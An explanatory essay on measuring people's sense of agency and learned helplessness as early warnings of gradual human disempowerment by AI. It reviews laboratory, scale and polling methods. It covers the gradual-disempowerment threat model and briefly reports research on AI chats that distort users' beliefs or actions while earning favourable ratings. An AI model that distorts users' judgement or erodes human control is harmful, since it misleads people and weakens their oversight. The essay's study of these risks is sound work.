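# Measuring People's Sense of Agency as a Warning Sign During AI Deployment

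## What does it mean to lose agency to AI, and why ask people about it?

A person's sense of agency is their experience of causing and controlling their own actions and their effects. Psychologists study it mostly in laboratory experiments that use buttons and tones. As AI systems take over tasks and decisions, people may lose influence over their work, their lives and the institutions that govern them. If people feel that loss as it happens, regular surveys asking how much control they have could detect it while there is still time to respond.

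Whether such a survey would work depends on both how much influence people have and how much they feel they have, which are easy to confuse. The worry about AI concerns people's actual influence, but a questionnaire can measure only how much they feel they have.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly, whereas much writing about catastrophic AI risk focuses on a powerful system seizing control suddenly. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because the systems need people in order to run. A firm that needs workers has to offer terms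 they will accept. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated, even if its ministers don't care about them.

AI weakens that need. Once machines do the labour and the thinking more cheaply, a firm or ministry that still relies on people falls behind one that doesn't, and the implicit pressure to serve people fades. People's explicit means of influence weaken too, since a consumer without a wage has little to spend. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The losses also spread between domains, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which shape the economy in turn. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential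 catastrophe.

Their precedent is the rentier state, a country whose government gets much of its income from oil or minerals and so depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. Such governments tend to give citizens less say. The precedent is only partial, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, but it shows the same mechanism operating without AI. Citizens can live comfortably on oil money and have very little power over the state, so prosperity is a poor guide to people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to mask lost influence in much the same way.

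Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, disputes the argument, asking "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" It points out that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. It argues that the same should hold for AIs, which would have to collude across rival countries to push humanity aside, so checks and balances should last. The point about collusion doesn't seem to answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that each institution follow its own incentives. The question about the past is harder to answer, because claiming that people have lost influence requires knowing how much they had before, and nobody has measured that for most institutions.

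Another objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that only makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that real societies reflect on their condition, interpret what a technology is doing to them, and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues think the harm may go unrecognised. Repeated surveys could help to settle whether people notice. If Jedlička is right, reports of lost control should rise early and conspicuously.

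### Influence and the feeling of influence

Actual influence is how far outcomes would change if a person or group chose differently. One measures it by changing the choice, holding everything else fixed and seeing what happens. This test doesn't measure the sense of agency. *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* describes that sense as part of the agent's subjective experience, which doesn't simply reflect objective reality. People can therefore feel they have more or less influence than they do.

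| | Sense of agency high | Sense of agency low |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual influence high** | A café owner rewrites the menu, and customers eat the new dishes | A night nurse thinks nobody reads the ward notes, though doctors change doses because of them |
| **Actual influence low** | A pedestrian presses the button at a crossing whose lights run on a fixed timer | A passenger sits in a train that has stopped in a tunnel |

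If everyone were like the café owner or the passenger, a questionnaire would be as good as a direct measurement. But people like the pedestrian report control they don't have, which leads to missed alarms. A manager who approves whatever shortlist of job candidates the software proposes may be in this position, feeling in charge because they make the final click. People like the nurse cause false alarms by reporting a loss of control that hasn't occurred.

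Some error of this kind is tolerable in a warning system, because the system needs to detect changes in influence and doesn't need to measure its level accurately. If ten in every hundred employees overrate their say both this year and next, a real fall in influence will still lower the average score. The warning becomes unreliable if the error grows along with the loss, so that people start to feel in charge of a process just as it stops responding to them.

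Another difference is that gradual disempowerment concerns humanity, or at least large groups, while a survey questions individuals. An electorate decides an election, but one voter almost never changes the result. A government could therefore stop responding to its electorate without any single voter's influence changing noticeably. Questions about a person's own work or daily life will miss this, so a survey would also have to ask how much influence people like the respondent have.

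### Why adoption figures are not enough

Counting how much people use AI is simpler than asking them about their agency, and such counts already exist. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker found in August 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their job, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. These numbers would be a sufficient warning if people lost influence in proportion to how much they used AI.

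Adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that extend what a person can do from uses that replace their judgement. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they aren't necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many of them will welcome the help. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about skill in *Who's in Charge?*. They don't count it as a loss of empowerment when someone who has GPS loses the ability to navigate by the stars.

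Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is close to a real-life version of the programmer example. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Judged by authorship alone, the engineers would have almost no influence left. Yet the most senior staff still decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They mostly kept high-level design and strategy for themselves.

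That survey is over a year old, it covers a company that sells the product, and staff said the line between what they delegate and what they keep was still shifting. The evidence that engineers kept control also comes largely from what they told the company, and people misjudge their own work with AI. Anthropic itself cites a study by the research nonprofit METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Interpreting the adoption figure therefore requires self-reports that have themselves been checked.

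The forum post suggests combining several kinds of evidence, including interviews with the people who use AI in a given sector. It lists self-report as one possible sign of disempowerment. Another is a declining ability to predict what a system will do. The post illustrates this with a remote control for the universe whose buttons are unlabelled, which wouldn't give its owner much power. A further sign is rubber-stamping, where a person approves AI decisions without real scrutiny. An investigator can test for that by slipping in cases the overseer ought to flag and counting how many get through. One reply warns that such tests will tend to catch failures that are easy to anticipate, and will miss overseers who see the problem but have institutional reasons to keep quiet.

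Even rough self-reports show differences in people's experiences of AI that a count of users misses. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 US adults in May 2026, and 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. But 39% also said AI had improved their decision-making, while 6% said it had worsened it.

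### Would people notice in time?

The best reason to expect an early signal from surveys is that workers tend to lose control over their work before they lose their jobs. An employer who brings in AI may first let it set the sequence of tasks, then the method, then the standard, while the worker keeps the same title and pay. Researchers call a worker's say over such matters task discretion. Employment statistics don't change until the job is lost, but the worker could report the lost discretion at once. Surveys can also cover places where nobody counts decisions, such as homes. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that include ways of counting how many decisions AI makes, but none that measures how much control people feel they have.

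People's beliefs about their control also matter because a belief can become real through its consequences, an old idea in sociology that Jedlička draws on. For example, customers who think a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, the nurse in the table who believes that nobody reads the notes may stop writing them. The mistaken feeling would then have caused an actual loss of influence, so what looked like a false alarm would have been an early warning.

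Surveys may miss a gradual loss of agency because people get used to change. Someone whose choices shrink a little each year may compare each year only with the one before and keep answering "about the same". Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, argue that gradual erosion is dangerous because no single change looks catastrophic, so they want organisations to track over time who actually decides. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that human control will shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority, though it offers some hope that studies following the same systems over time could detect it.

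People may also like interactions that reduce their agency. Sharma and colleagues, who searched chat logs for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, think such distortion can compound without the user realising it. In its summary of that research, Anthropic reports that users tended to rate these exchanges favourably in the moment, but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. Rating a chat is very different from answering a survey about control over one's life. Still, if survey answers followed the same pattern, they would turn negative too late to serve as an early warning.

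### What a measure has to do

Three kinds of instrument could supply the questions. Sense-of-agency instruments measure how much people feel they cause their own actions and the consequences. Learned-helplessness instruments measure the passivity that people develop after experiencing outcomes their actions could not affect. Meaningful-work scales measure how worthwhile, significant or purposeful people find their own jobs.

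Within the first family, *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* separates the judgement of agency from the feeling of agency. The judgement is a person's considered view of whether they caused something, and the feeling is the immediate sense of control that comes with acting. As *How aging shapes our sense of agency* notes, researchers mostly measure the judgement by questionnaire and can measure the feeling only indirectly. A national survey would therefore collect judgements, which beliefs and context can influence.

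Any of these instruments must be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when nothing has changed. If a worker rates how much say they have over the order of their tasks as 3 on Monday and 8 a week later, but the job is the same, the question is unreliable.

Validity means that the instrument measures what its users think it measures, and a reliable question can still lack it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI. This measures what people want, not how much control they feel they have now. Answer options can also affect results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI and finds that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center poll. All five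 surveys still found more negative views than positive ones. But if an agency survey added a middle option partway through its run, its results could show a trend even if people's sense of agency had not changed.

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose half the staff of an office rate their control at 4 out of 10 and the other half at 8. The average is 6, every score is 2 points from it, and the standard deviation is 2. An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, so readers can compare results from scales of different lengths. If staff with a new AI tool average 5.5 and staff without it average 6, the effect size is (5.5 − 6) / 2, or −0.25, which is small by the usual convention. If the scores were bell-shaped, about 60% of the staff without the tool would score above the average of those who have it.

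The requirements for a leading indicator are stricter, because it has to change reliably before the thing it is meant to predict. Building permits lead construction because a firm needs a permit before it can start building. A fall in reported control would have to precede the fall in people's influence, or at least the external indicators of it, such as employment figures or the proportion of decisions that AI makes. This pattern would have to hold in many workplaces or countries, and reported control couldn't also fall in just as many places where no loss of influence followed. Reported control would also have to improve on forecasts made from last year's employment figures alone. The warning has to come early enough to act on, and two weeks would be enough time for a union to call a meeting but not for a parliament to pass a law.

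## How is the sense of agency measured?

Researchers have measured the sense of agency at several scales, from control over a beep to control over the course of one's life. Laboratory tests time a single keypress, questionnaires cover a person's general experience of control, and pollsters ask one-line questions in national surveys. The laboratory tests are precise but capture very little of what matters for gradual disempowerment. The broader questions are more relevant, but it is much harder to tell why people's answers changed.

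The sense of agency is hard to study because people hardly notice the experience of controlling an action, even one as simple as a keypress. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) calls this experience "phenomenologically thin", unlike seeing, which is vivid and stable. Asking people directly doesn't help much. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. Experimenters therefore looked for a side effect of acting that they could measure without mentioning agency.

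### Timing a keypress

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, introduced intentional binding, the best known of these side effects. The participant watches a hand sweep round a dial called a Libet clock, presses a key at a moment of their choosing and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials the participant reports where the hand was at the keypress, and in others where it was at the tone. In baseline blocks, the participant either presses the key and no tone follows, or hears the tone without pressing the key.

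People judge a keypress to happen slightly later when it causes a tone than when it doesn't, and they judge the tone to happen slightly earlier when they caused it. Suppose one participant's keypress judgment shifts 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and their tone judgment shifts 45 milliseconds earlier. The 250-millisecond gap between the keypress and the tone then feels like 250 − 15 − 45 = 190 milliseconds. The perceived gap did not shrink when participants' movements were passive rather than voluntary, so researchers took the shrinking as a sign of the sense of agency.

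Interval estimation doesn't use a clock. Participants estimate how many milliseconds passed between the keypress and its effect. This is quicker and suits tasks that keep the eyes busy, but it can't distinguish a shift in the perceived time of the action from a shift in the perceived time of the outcome. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, used it with 26 people in virtual reality. Participants judged the delay before a tone to be 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed a button themselves, 308 when the button went down by itself, and 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. Binding is the difference between the active condition and a baseline, so it was 37 or 64 milliseconds, depending on the baseline. The true delays averaged 467 milliseconds, so participants heavily underestimated them even when they hadn't pressed the button.

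Researchers disagree about whether this difference measures agency at all. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard, 2025) pooled 75 published studies of the clock method. It found a modest shift in the judged time of the action and a large shift in the judged time of the outcome. Both shifts depended on how voluntary the action was, and the team regards binding as a reliable measure. Pooling published studies can exaggerate an effect if experiments that found nothing went unpublished, though the dependence on voluntariness is harder to explain that way.

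Critics reply that intention isn't the only difference between a voluntary keypress and a passive event, since the person pressing the key also knows when the event is coming and has an obvious cause for the tone. Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, designed the virtual-reality setup that Wiesing and Zimmermann later copied. They matched what participants saw and felt across conditions, and found just as much binding when people watched a hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, made voluntary movements, passive movements and external signals about equally predictable. Participants judged the interval after a voluntary movement to be no shorter than the interval after a passive one, though both seemed shorter than the interval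 after an external signal. Mechanical causes also produce binding, according to *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*.

Wiesing and Zimmermann, by contrast, found that participants compressed time most when they acted. They suspected that Suzuki and colleagues had missed the difference by mixing short and long delays at random, which draws people's guesses towards the average. But when Wiesing and Zimmermann mixed the delays in a second experiment, they still found more compression for active presses. This counts against Suzuki and colleagues' result but leaves the disagreement unexplained.

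Two further findings suggest that binding is unlikely to be a good way to detect lost influence. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) compared people acting alone, with a human partner and with a computer-controlled partner. Binding was about the same in all three conditions, even when the computer had taken control. It matched people's reported agency only in the human pairs, where those who led showed more of both. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding fell as people learned a task, although learning gives people more control over the task. If binding mostly reflects how predictable an outcome is, it could stay the same when someone works with a dependable AI system, even as that person's influence shrinks.

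The test also has practical limits. A warning system would have to test thousands of people over the internet, and *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) found that online results depend on the procedure. Participants who typed an estimate of the interval showed different and often opposing patterns from those who reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The test also covers only a second or so, but the consequences of an AI's decision about a loan or a job may take months to arrive. Kong (2026) adds that generative AI can influence people while they are forming a decision, before there is an action to time. For example, an employee who adopts a chatbot's recommendation clicks "approve" voluntarily, even though the chatbot influenced the decision.

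### Telling a computer what to do

People often use AI by giving it an instruction and letting it act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied a simplified version of this in two online experiments, measuring the feeling of agency through binding and the judgement of agency through a direct question.

In the first experiment, participants pressed a key, which set off a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. In the specific condition, they pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated the direction they had chosen. After each round, they estimated the time between the keypress and the beep, the beep and the voice, or the voice and the movement.

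The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the gap between keypress and beep and overestimated the gap between voice and movement. They did not clearly underestimate or overestimate the gap between beep and voice. Choosing the direction made no difference to these judgments. Didion and colleagues concluded that participants felt agency over the beep and none over the square.

The square's movement served no purpose in the first experiment, so the second was a game in which a ghost moved left or right and gained or lost ten points. The voice now responded directly to the keypress, without a beep first, because computers don't usually beep before they respond. Players who could choose the direction went for the points in 99% of rounds, so they evidently cared about the result. The 47 people in the analysis compressed the gap between keypress and voice by about 42 milliseconds, after adjustment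 for its length. They didn't compress the gap between voice and movement, and again it made no difference whether their command was specific.

Their judgements looked different. After 18 rounds, players rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost's last movement. Those who had chosen the direction mostly gave high ratings, while those who had only pressed the space bar mostly gave low ones whether the ghost had won or lost points. Didion and colleagues conclude that people who instruct a computer may have no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome but still judge, on reflection, that they caused it.

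The claim about feeling is weaker than it looks, because neither experiment had a passive baseline. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) argue in *The sense of agency in near and far space* that misjudging an interval isn't in itself binding, since people misjudge intervals in many situations. Measuring binding requires comparing that error with the error people make on the same interval when they did nothing, which Wiesing and Zimmermann's figures show can be large.

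The statistics also limit what the results show. Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of interval length, then tested whether the leftover errors differed from zero. In an ordinary regression, the leftover errors average zero across all the trials, so if those for one gap fall below zero, those for another must rise above it. The results therefore show that people compressed the gap after their own keypress more than the gap after the computer's voice, but not that they felt no agency over the ghost. The raw errors showed a similar pattern in the first experiment, but people may also time a gap that starts with a spoken word differently from one that starts with a keypress.

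The judgements are more encouraging for anyone planning a survey. Players who chose the direction determined where the ghost went, while players who pressed the space bar didn't. Their ratings matched their actual influence, but the binding measure was the same in both conditions. However, the game made it very easy to see who had chosen what. In an earlier study that Didion and colleagues describe, people who worked with a computer partner showed no binding, but judged that they had caused an outcome when the experimenters told them so. This suggests that judgements can reflect what people have been told as well as what they did.

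The game used a script, not an AI model, to repeat a direction or draw one at random. Didion and colleagues warn that they can't show their results would apply to personal agents or remote surgery. An AI agent that interprets a vague request and takes forty steps to carry it out falls somewhere between their two conditions, and their experiments didn't test how people would judge their own part in the result.

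Other experiments confirm that people's feeling of agency doesn't always match their judgement of it. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, had the same people complete several tests. Binding correlated neither with people's ratings of their agency nor with sensory attenuation, another indirect measure, which relies on people perceiving the effects of their own actions as weaker. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, shifted ratings and binding in different directions, and think the two draw on different information. So a survey organiser couldn't use binding to check whether respondents' answers about control are right.

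### The Sense of Agency Scale

In experiments, people rate their sense of agency over one event. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) designed *The Sense of Agency Scale* to measure how much agency people believe they have in general. They wrote 36 statements and kept the 13 that were clearest and covered the idea best. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Tapal and colleagues found that the answers formed two dimensions, not the single one they had expected. The sense of positive agency includes statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "The decision whether and when to act is within my hands". The sense of negative agency includes "Nothing I do is actually voluntary" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". The correlation between the two was about −0.39, whereas it would be close to −1 if they were opposite ends of one dimension.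 Someone can therefore feel in charge of their actions and also feel, to a fair degree, that things just happen. A survey that used only the positive statements could miss a rise in agreement with the negative ones.

The first sample was 236 people from the University of Haifa's student pool, with an average age of 24. The second was 408 members of a commercial online panel in Israel, with an average age of 40. Across both samples, the reliability of the two subscales was between 0.75 and 0.80, which means that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in scores was noise. That is a lot of noise for a clinician assessing one patient, but it matters little for a national average because random errors cancel out. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents has a standard error of 1/√1000, or about 0.03 points, so a fall of 0.2 points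 would be easy to detect.

Two months later, 91 of the students answered again. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency, which Tapal and colleagues take as evidence that the scale measures something stable about a person.

A retest correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose five employees score 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3 on positive agency, and a year later, after their firm has automated most of their decisions, they score 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Everyone has dropped by a point, but the correlation is 1 because each person is still the same distance from the group's average. The retest correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 therefore don't show whether the scale can detect a general decline. Testing that would require comparing average scores before and after an event known to reduce people's control.

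The scale's content is a more serious obstacle. Tapal and colleagues designed the scale to separate agency from success in getting what one wants, and several statements concern control of one's own body, such as "My movements are automatic—my body simply makes them". After they allowed for depression and related beliefs, negative agency still correlated at 0.35 with obsessive-compulsive symptoms. This suggests that the subscale picks up disturbances in how people experience their own thoughts and movements. Someone whose decisions no longer matter at work could truthfully give nearly every positive statement the highest score.

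Researchers can instead write the statements about a particular technology. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses six questions about household robots. Rewording or translating a scale creates a new instrument, so its reliability needs checking again. Tapal and colleagues validated only the Hebrew version of their scale and cautioned against using the English version until someone had tested it. The Turkish version was validated separately for the same reason.

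### Locus of control, mastery and self-efficacy

Psychologists had questionnaires about control long before the Sense of Agency Scale, and several have decades of data. An example shows how the questionnaires differ. A lorry driver used to choose the route, the stops and the order of deliveries. The haulage firm now uses software to set all three, and the driver follows its instructions.

Locus of control is a person's belief about whether what happens to them depends on their own conduct or on luck, fate and other people. The psychologist Julian Rotter's 1966 scale asks respondents to choose between paired statements, such as one that blames misfortune on bad luck and one that blames it on people's own mistakes. A delivery driver who relies on software might come to blame it for a late delivery, which would be a shift towards an external locus of control. The Sense of Agency Scale might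 not detect this shift, because the driver still steers the vehicle.

Mastery is closer to what people usually mean by being in control of their lives. The usual scale, which Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published in 1978, has seven statements, including "I have little control over the things that happen to me". The driver's answer would cover debts, health and family as well as the route.

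Self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to do something, such as driving through snow or keeping to a schedule. That ability can grow while a person's influence shrinks. If software makes difficult days easier, a driver may feel more capable while deciding less. Scores on a self-efficacy scale could therefore rise during the change that a warning system is supposed to catch.

Tapal and colleagues gave their panel several of these questionnaires. External locus of control had a correlation of −0.35 with positive agency and 0.33 with negative agency, so each pair shared only about 12% of its variation. For the three parts of a general self-efficacy scale, the correlations ranged in size from 0.27 to 0.43. The strongest correlation, 0.49, was between positive agency and a belief in free will. This complicates comparisons between countries, because differences in scores could partly come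 from philosophical or religious outlook.

These modest correlations justify treating agency as a separate idea. But they come from comparing different people at one moment, so they don't show that the scales would diverge over time. Something that affected everyone might still move all the scores together.

A population's average locus of control can also change substantially. *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) pooled decades of samples of American students and found that the average student in 2002 had a more external locus of control than about 80% of students in the early 1960s. This change of roughly 0.8 standard deviations happened without AI. A questionnaire can therefore detect a slow change across a generation, but a similar change today would not show that AI was the cause, and it would have taken forty years to build up.

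### One question for a whole country

Long scales are expensive to include in a national poll, so most population data come from single questions. The World Values Survey, an international research programme that began in 1981, has respondents rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out. Between the early 1980s and 2007, the average rating rose in most of the countries the survey followed, as many of them grew richer and more democratic.

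The question has the great advantage of a long record in many countries. But it combines choice and control in one number, and AI could affect them differently. A person with an AI assistant may have far more options for what to watch, study or buy, but less say over what their employer or bank decides about them. The survey also runs in waves about five years apart (the seventh lasted from 2017 to 2022), so a loss of influence that began just after a country's interviews might not appear in the data for about five years.

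Gallup runs its World Poll more often. In most years it asks people in more than a hundred countries whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In the United States, the satisfied share fell from 91% in 2006 to 79% in 2013 and was lower still in the early 2020s. Worldwide, satisfaction rose over the same years. The American decline began long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an analyst who looked only at data from 2022 onward could easily blame AI for an older trend.

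A choice between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" also hides gradual change. Someone who goes from delighted to barely content gives the same answer throughout, so the decline appears in the figures only if they become dissatisfied. The answers measure satisfaction, not control, and people who expect little freedom can be satisfied with little.

### Whose control?

All these instruments, from the clock to the World Poll, concern the control of one person, whereas gradual disempowerment is largely a collective loss.

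*The sense of agency in joint action* (Loehr, 2022) illustrates the difference between individual and joint agency with the example of two people carrying a heavy couch. Each can have a sense that "I moved my end" and also that "we moved the couch together". Most population questions cover only the individual sense of agency.

Political efficacy comes closest to covering the rest. Political scientists divide it into internal efficacy (a person's confidence that they can understand and take part in politics) and external efficacy (their belief that government responds to people like them). Since 1952, the American National Election Studies have recorded whether people agree that "people like me" have no say in what the government does. About three in ten agreed in the 1950s and about four in ten by the 1970s. A 2023 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, found that about 30%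 of people felt their political system let people like them have a say.

This wording is the best suited of the existing questions because it refers to a group, but it has weaknesses. In the same OECD survey, 69% of those who felt they had a say trusted their national government, against 22% of those who felt they had none. An unpopular government could therefore lower the share of people who feel they have a say, and an election could raise it again, without any change in who makes decisions. "People like me" also invites comparison with other people, such as the rich or the well connected. If officials handed their decisions to AI, a respondent who had always thought that the powerful ignored them might notice no difference. Those who already give the lowest possible answer cannot report a further loss.

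The question also covers only government, while Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis extends to the economy and culture. Pollsters have no measure as well established for how much say people have, as a group, over employers or the media.

In the lorry driver's case, the choice of instrument could decide whether anyone sees a loss. The table gives the likely result for each instrument if the firm's software takes over the route. These results are inferences from what each instrument covers, since nobody has tried them all on one such change.

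| Instrument | Whose control, over what | Likely result for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional binding | One person's, over an effect a moment later | No change, because the brakes and buttons still respond at once |
| Sense of Agency Scale | One person's, over their actions in general | Little change, because the driver still steers and stops at will |
| The same statements rewritten about the route | One person's, over a named task | A clear fall |
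| Locus of control | One person's, over what happens to them | A slow shift, if delays come to seem like the software's doing |
| Mastery | One person's, over their life | A small fall, hard to separate from money or health |
| Self-efficacy | One person's ability to do something | No change, or a rise if the work gets easier |
| World Values Survey and Gallup questions | One person's, over the course of their life | A small change at most |
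| External political efficacy | People like the respondent, over government | No change, even if every haulage firm does the same |

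## How is learned helplessness measured, and does AI use produce it?

The lorry driver who has lost control of the route may also stop trying. If the depot ignores every report of a closed road, the driver may stop sending them and stay quiet even after the firm hires someone who would read them. Psychologists call this learned helplessness.

Helplessness could be a useful warning sign because researchers can observe whether people give up instead of relying on what they say. It would also be harmful in itself, since people who stop trying lose influence they could have kept. But the classic experiments used pain, noise and failure to produce helplessness, whereas AI mostly helps people succeed, so the theory may not apply.

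### Shocks that a dog could or could not stop

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier ran the best-known experiment in 1967. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group lay in a hammock and received electric shocks, which they could end by pressing a panel with their nose. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first, and its shocks began and ended when its partner's did, but pressing its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

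A day later, every dog went into a box with two compartments, where jumping over a low barrier ended the shock. Dogs from the first and third groups soon learned to jump. Six of the eight dogs from the second group never escaped.

Pain alone can't explain this result, because the paired dogs had received the same number, length and pattern of shocks. The only difference was whether the dog's own action had ended the shocks. If the experimenters had only compared shocked dogs with unshocked ones, they could not have separated the effect of having no control from that of being hurt. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, complain that many later studies leave out the group with control. Some effects of shock, such as a weaker preference for sugar water in rats, are just as large when the animal can stop the shock.

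Not every dog became helpless, and the effect sometimes faded. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, a third later escaped as well as untreated dogs. Passivity disappeared within two days after a single session, but dogs that had several sessions were still passive a week later. Dogs that had first learned to stop a shock didn't become helpless when they later received shocks they couldn't stop. Seligman and Maier called this protection immunisation.

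### Control as a difference between two probabilities

Maier and Seligman define control by comparing what happens when an animal acts with what happens when it doesn't. The difference is called the contingency:

contingency = P(outcome if I act) − P(outcome if I do not)

If a rat gets food half the time when it presses a lever and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, the contingency is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A negative contingency also gives the rat control, because it can get more food by not pressing the lever. An outcome is uncontrollable only if the contingency is zero for everything the animal could do, as it was for the paired dogs.

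An invented example shows how AI could raise someone's success rate while making their effort nearly irrelevant. A clerk answers customers' complaints, and a reply succeeds if the supervisor accepts it. Without AI, the supervisor accepts 80% of careful replies and 20% of hasty ones, so the contingency of careful work is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. With AI drafts, the supervisor accepts 95% of those the clerk checks and rewrites and 92% of those the clerk forwards unread, so the contingency falls to 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03.

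The clerk succeeds more often than before, and might well tell a pollster that work is going better. But the outcome is still controllable in Maier and Seligman's sense, because it depends on whether the clerk asks for a draft. A clerk who makes no other effort succeeds 92% of the time with a draft and 20% without one, so the contingency of asking is 0.72. The clerk's control has moved from writing to asking, and would disappear if the firm had the AI answer every complaint whatever the clerk did. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect helplessness from automation that people can't influence than from a chatbot they choose to consult.

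### From dogs to students

Hiroto (1974) repeated the experiment with college students and loud noise. One group could stop the noise by pressing a button, a second heard the same noise but could not stop it, and a third heard none. Everyone then sat at a device where they could end the noise by moving a hand from one side to the other. Most of the students who could not stop the earlier noise sat and endured it. Hiroto also told half the students that the second task depended on skill and the other half that it depended on chance. Those told it was chance did worse in all three groups, which suggests that believing they lack control can make people try less, even if they have not lost any control.

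Helplessness can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave some students insoluble problems and others inescapable noise. The students given insoluble problems later failed to escape noise that they could have stopped, and those exposed to inescapable noise later solved fewer anagrams.

Experiments on learned helplessness usually measure giving up in behaviour, by counting the trials on which someone makes no attempt or recording how long they try before they stop. Other measures test whether people notice that their actions work. In one experiment that Maier and Seligman report, the letters of every anagram were scrambled in the same order. Among students who weren't depressed, those who had heard inescapable noise solved an average of 6.9 anagrams in a row before they saw the pattern, compared with 4.5 for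 those who could stop the noise and 3.7 for those who heard none. In another experiment, students sorted cards and rated their chance of succeeding on the next round. The ratings of those who had heard inescapable noise hardly changed after a success or a failure.

This slowness to notice control could cause false alarms in a survey, because a worker who became helpless under one manager might keep reporting no influence under a better one.

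### Two revisions of the theory

Not everyone in these experiments became helpless, and the original theory didn't explain why. Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised it in 1978 to include how people explain their failures. Their version classifies the causes people give by whether they are internal (lying in the person), stable (likely to persist) and global (affecting many parts of life). Suppose a programmer can't fix a fault while the AI service is down. If the programmer concludes "I'm no good at technical things", the explanation is internal, stable and global, and the theory predicts lasting passivity in many tasks. If the programmer instead blames an obscure fault and a long day, the theory predicts a quick recovery.

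In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their original theory. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and that animals learn they have control. They had previously thought that animals become passive because they learn they have no control.

Baratta and colleagues describe the evidence, most of it from male rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. The serotonin they release inhibits escape and heightens fear. If a rat learns that it can end the shock by turning a wheel, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this control and reduce the brainstem's response. Blocking the brainstem cells prevents inescapable shock from making rats passive, and activating them with a drug makes rats passive without any shock. Learning that they have control also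 changes how rats' prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which would explain immunisation.

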